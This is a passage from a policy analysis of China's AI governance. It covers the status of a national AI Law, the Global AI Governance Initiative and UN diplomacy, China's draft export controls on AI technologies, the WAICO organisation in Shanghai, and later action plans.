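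The framework could still lead to binding rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to put it into practice. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, application and scale of use. This would give China the tiers that its chatbot rules mostly lack. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States would. They also point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect this to change. Loss of control over AI may therefore get its own standard without becoming a priority for the officials who enforce the rules.

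### Where an AI Law stands

In the Chinese text, chapter four promises to speed up "related legislative work" (相关立法工作) on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving. It does not mention an AI Law, so the promise could be kept without passing one. The State Council dropped the draft AI Law from its 2025 legislative plan. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, hardly changed its own plan, which again called for "legislative projects" on AI's healthy development.

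Zhang Linghan, who led work on one expert draft of an AI Law, denied in the *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that legislation had stalled. She argued that annual plans are not rigid and that AI requires changes throughout the legal system. AI Safety in China reports that, besides the small, quick rules, she expected lawmakers to add AI provisions to laws they were already revising and eventually pass comprehensive legislation. One of her examples was assisted driving, which a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law could address.

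Events have supported her on this. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that draft revisions to the road safety law reached the NPC's standing committee on 25 August 2026 with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. This is also the clearest progress on the white paper's promise, since autonomous driving was one of the three fields it covered. The new article in the Cybersecurity Law also fits her account.

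Local governments have been making their own AI rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news agency's magazine 瞭望, calls these rules useful experiments that prepare the way for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. The article uses the verb 构建 for creating those national rules, and here it can only refer to future work. The white paper uses the same verb for AI regulation.

Still, Zhang's account is hard to disprove, because almost any rule that mentions AI counts as progress. It also doesn't explain why the government keeps promising to go faster. In spring 2026, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would speed up research on AI legislation that year. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported an intention to accelerate it. At the NDRC briefing on 31 July, Jiang Yi went further and promised to speed up the AI Law itself,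 according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報's *發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

The most detailed promise came on 3 November 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, announced faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so the government now intends to pursue the general law and the narrower ones together. Wang said the comprehensive law would help build the "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱) of China's AI legislation, a common image for the main frame of a house. The white paper had used the same image for the whole national security system, but described that framework as already in place.

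Caixin noted at the time that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. Three days later, the NPC's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI Law among them, but the committee did ratify an agreement to set up an international AI organisation.

Scholars have meanwhile continued to draft AI laws. A group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its model law in March 2025, and a Zhejiang University draft followed in October 2026. Zhou's version would require licences for high-risk uses of AI, though a homework helper might well not need one. It would also protect employees who report that their company has distorted the results of a security assessment, according to AI Safety in China. This protection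 could matter a good deal even at the homework company, because it does much of the testing itself under the current standards.

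## Common security and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Chapter five of the white paper extends the holistic approach to foreign policy. It describes the Global Security Initiative (GSI), Xi's 2022 proposal for international security, as the "global element" (世界篇) of that approach. AI comes near the end of the chapter, under security cooperation in emerging fields. The chapter presents AI mainly as something countries should share.

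### How AI entered China's security diplomacy

The GSI's six commitments are to pursue "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, respect every state's sovereignty and territory, follow the UN Charter, take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously, settle disputes by negotiation, and protect both traditional and non-traditional security. The English version has five bullet points because the translators merged the fourth commitment with the third. By the end of 2024, according to the white paper, 119 countries and international organisations had endorsed or welcomed the GSI. The commitments are so general that most governments could endorse or welcome the initiative without giving up much.

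Common security matters most for AI. *China's National Security in the New Era* defines it as respecting every country's security, and adds that no country should "seek its own security at the expense of others".

*The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which the Chinese government published in February 2023, already called for international AI norms with broad participation. Xi announced the separate Global AI Governance Initiative that October, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson quoted by China Daily described the AI initiative as part of the effort to advance the Global Security Initiative and two related initiatives, on development and civilisation.

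China's UN ambassador then sent the text of the Initiative to the Secretary-General. The *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists it under agenda items including sustainable development and the ban on biological weapons. So Beijing presented the Initiative from the start as both a development and a security proposal.

### What the Initiative proposes

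The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, makes eleven proposals. Its preamble repeats the four adjectives the GSI applies to security (common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable) and calls on countries to put equal emphasis on development and security.

Several proposals call for AI that is people-centred, serves good ends, protects privacy and avoids bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. Few governments would object to these values. The proposal on sovereignty is more contentious. It calls for anyone supplying AI abroad to obey local laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems". This would protect a democracy from foreign deepfakes during an election, but it would also support a government that wants foreign chatbots to follow its censorship rules.

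The Initiative is more specific about AI's dangers than the white paper is. It calls for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It urges all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, though it does not propose to ban any weapon. It also calls for testing based on risk levels, and for developers to make AI more predictable and keep it under human control.

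The remaining proposals are mostly about access and power. The Initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and for AI to be available to the public under open-source terms. It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The Initiative has no means of enforcement, but it supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

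### What chapter five repeats

The white paper's AI passage is much shorter than the Initiative, and the two overlap unevenly.

| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | White paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI, AI for good | proposed for all countries | repeated in chapter five |
| Openness | open-source terms, no exclusive groups | no walls or decoupling, but nothing on open source |
| Developing countries | assistance and a stronger voice | UN resolution and Group of Friends |
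| Risk testing | proposed for all countries | a Chinese assessment system, in chapter three |
| Human control | AI always under human control | absent |
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | joint prevention | absent for AI |
| Military AI | prudence, especially by major countries | absent |
| Bias against groups of people | avoid it in data, algorithms and products | absent |
| International AI institution | discussions within the UN | absent |

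The Initiative and the white paper both use the word "discrimination", but the Initiative's proposal on fairness applies it to people, as when a hiring program marks down women. Chapter five of the white paper uses the word in a slogan about pursuing equality among countries.

The white paper keeps part of the Initiative's treatment of risk testing. Chapter three repeats the Initiative's phrases on agile governance, tiered management and rapid response almost word for word, but uses them to describe China's domestic rules for emerging fields. The Initiative had proposed them for all countries in 2023.

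Chapter five names the Initiative, which may be why it doesn't repeat the provisions on danger. But it does include three slogans about openness, and its omission of military AI is odd because the same passage covers the military use of drones and an arms race in outer space.

### The UN resolution and the Group of Friends

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The resolution passed by consensus, with the support of the United States. It recommends cooperation but does not oblige any state to pay for it.

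China and Zambia later started a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Any UN members interested in a subject can form an informal group of this kind. The English version of the white paper mistakenly says that the General Assembly "established" the Group after it "adopted" the resolution. In the Chinese version, the unstated subject of the sentence is China, which promoted the resolution and set up (成立) the Group.

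The mistake makes the Group look more official than it is. A body created by the General Assembly would have a mandate from the whole membership, while a group of friends can speak only for the states that join. The translation also renders 协商一致 ("by consensus") as "unanimously". Consensus requires only that nobody objects strongly enough to ask for a vote.

### The argument for open governance

Chapter five does not set out a formal argument about AI. Together with a few sentences from chapters one and four, though, it supports one like this:

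1. The risks of AI cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
2. No country may seek its own security at the expense of others.
3. A country that shuts others out of AI in the name of security does exactly that.
4. So countries should develop and govern AI openly, with the UN at the centre.

The first premise is easy to accept. An AI system that writes malicious software in one country can shut down a hospital in another.

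The second rule is attractive but hard to apply, because the two sides disagree about whose security is at stake and each can accuse the other of breaking it. Chapter four treats China's right to development as a non-negotiable part of its national security. On this view, American restrictions on advanced chips harm China's security as well as its trade. Supporters of the restrictions answer that the same chips can be used to train military and hacking systems, so selling them to China would make other countries less safe.

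The third premise is too broad. If a dangerous system can do harm anywhere, as the first premise holds, withholding it may protect everyone, including the countries that do not get it. The white paper accepts this reasoning for drones. A few lines after the AI passage, it presents China's ban on exporting civilian drones for military purposes as the conduct of a responsible major country. Chapter four also opposes only the "abuse" (滥用) of export controls. A defensible version of the premise would therefore be that exclusion is objectionable only when the danger is too small to justify it.

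Someone then has to judge the danger. Under the white paper's approach, this would presumably be the UN, which it calls the core platform for universal security and says should lead on global digital rules. But the three premises alone do not show that it should be the UN, since a smaller group of countries could also share AI openly. The argument also needs the premise that only the UN gives every country a fair say.

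### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that tests this argument. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The AI entries include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, a month before the public consultation closed.

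Beijing had condemned such US measures for years. In January 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the United States of overstretching national security and abusing export controls with its new AI rules, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). That October, the commerce ministry made the same accusations over a US blacklist of companies in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*. In July 2026, three months before the draft, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

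The commerce ministry defends the draft as a narrow measure that prevents misuse. It cites systems that can generate and modify malicious software by themselves, which could threaten critical infrastructure. AsiaOne reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and open-source exports that do need a licence would go through a simpler procedure. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry also calls the revision routine and not directed at any specific country.

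Parts of this defence are convincing. The danger of a system that writes its own malware could justify withholding a technology under the narrower third premise. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. Almost any government would want to keep these within its borders.

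Besides preventing misuse, the draft aims to protect core technologies. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gives this as a purpose, and analysts quoted by Global Times want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The draft covers design technologies for stacked AI chips. A country may have good commercial reasons to keep a chip design to itself, but doing so does little for anyone else's security. The draft also lists twelve solar technologies, which have no clear connection to malware.

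The exemption for online access leaves foreign users dependent on their Chinese suppliers. A hospital in Nairobi could use a Chinese model over the internet, but the supplier could cut it off at any time, and might need a licence to install a model containing restricted technology on the hospital's own servers. China is pursuing self-reliance in chips to escape this kind of dependence. The exemption for published models helps the hospital more, because a model it has already downloaded is hard to take back. But the American rules of January 2025 also left published model weights uncontrolled, so this exemption alone is not enough to tell a proper control from an abusive one.

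According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could close the online route that the October draft leaves open.

The draft weakens Beijing's complaint against Washington, though it doesn't contradict the white paper, which never opposed all export controls. Both governments now withhold AI technology, partly for safety and partly for advantage. Each decides for itself how much danger justifies doing so, and China did not ask the UN to set that threshold.

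### Washington, the UN and Shanghai

The United States rejects the last step of the argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He preferred to rely on national independence and sovereignty. The previous administration's support for the capacity-building resolution a year earlier is compatible with this position, because helping countries use AI gives the UN no power over American companies.

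The objection is weaker against what China has formally proposed than it would be against a world regulator. The Initiative asks for decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", so a state that disliked a rule could refuse it. Washington still has reason to be wary, because most UN members have no leading AI companies and could use a UN body to press for access to technology that the United States wants to withhold.

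China has continued to call for a UN role, publishing another white paper in June 2026, on global governance, that calls for UN-led governance of AI, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*. When the State Council Information Office launched the paper, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up preparations for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and welcomed all parties (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). A month later, Xi announced that WAICO had been established.

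WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that it can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. An organisation open to every country would fit the principle of common security better than a group of allies. But WAICO also gives China a leading position it would not have in a UN body in New York or Geneva, which makes it harder to take the phrase "the UN at the centre" literally.

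The two powers have handled some of the most serious risks without either institution. They agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. These agreements support the white paper's claim that countries need to cooperate on shared dangers, and show that rivals can do so while keeping their export controls.

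### From the 2025 Action Plan to the white paper of October 2026

China's later proposals fill some of the gaps in chapter five. In July 2025, two months after the white paper, China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *People's Daily* lists the plan's six principles: serving good and the people, respect for sovereignty, a focus on development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusion, and open cooperation. The plan also brought back risk testing as an international task and called on countries to share information about threats. But in an interview with Global Times (2025), Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University emphasised the plan's support for openness, innovation and open-source technology.

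Xi's speech at the conference a year later, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), has the same two themes. He wanted countries to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and to keep improving measures against loss of control. His own pledges were for development assistance. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with six regional groupings, and bring MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings, to 30 countries.

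A further action plan came out the same day. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight areas. Five concern the means of building and using AI: data, computing power, ecosystems, industry and talent. The other three are standards, governance and ethics.

On 31 October 2026, a white paper on China's international cooperation in AI application and governance was released at a conference in Beijing. Despite its name, it does not have the standing of the May 2025 document, because the State Council Information Office did not issue it. An AI school at Renmin University and a centre for cooperation with members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation compiled it with help from 24 institutions. It still has official connections, since one of these institutions belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission.

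Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released* treats AI mainly as a tool for development, and most of its cases are about farming, health, weather and training. On family farms in Brasilia, a Chinese-Brazilian project that combines AI with sensors and digital management cut the costs of materials and labour by 8 to 12 percent and raised yields of maize and sugarcane by 6 to 10 percent. The newspaper does not report how similar farms without the project did over the same period. In Niger, the Chinese company Airdoc and its partners, including the Gates Foundation, have completed a pilot of an eye-screening system that works offline and with low-cost cameras.

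"Development cooperation" is a better term than "aid" for China's AI projects abroad. The document describes how China moved from exporting single technologies and hardware to selling complete industry solutions, and then to sharing open-source models and training. Some of the projects may help poor countries while also winning customers for Chinese companies.

One case is Xi's weather system, which seven countries have in localised versions and more than 40 use through the cloud. An official could count this as security work under the May 2025 white paper, because flood warnings protect people and "sustainable" security includes development. But AI is helping to protect people from dangerous weather here and is not itself the danger.

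The document promises to coordinate on security governance and calls for AI to be "secure and controllable". Its main example of security and governance cooperation is a legal AI model from Renmin University, which is also researching AI and the rule of law with nearly 30 law schools. This work may help lawyers compare national rules, but it does not test AI systems for dangerous abilities or warn other governments of an accident.
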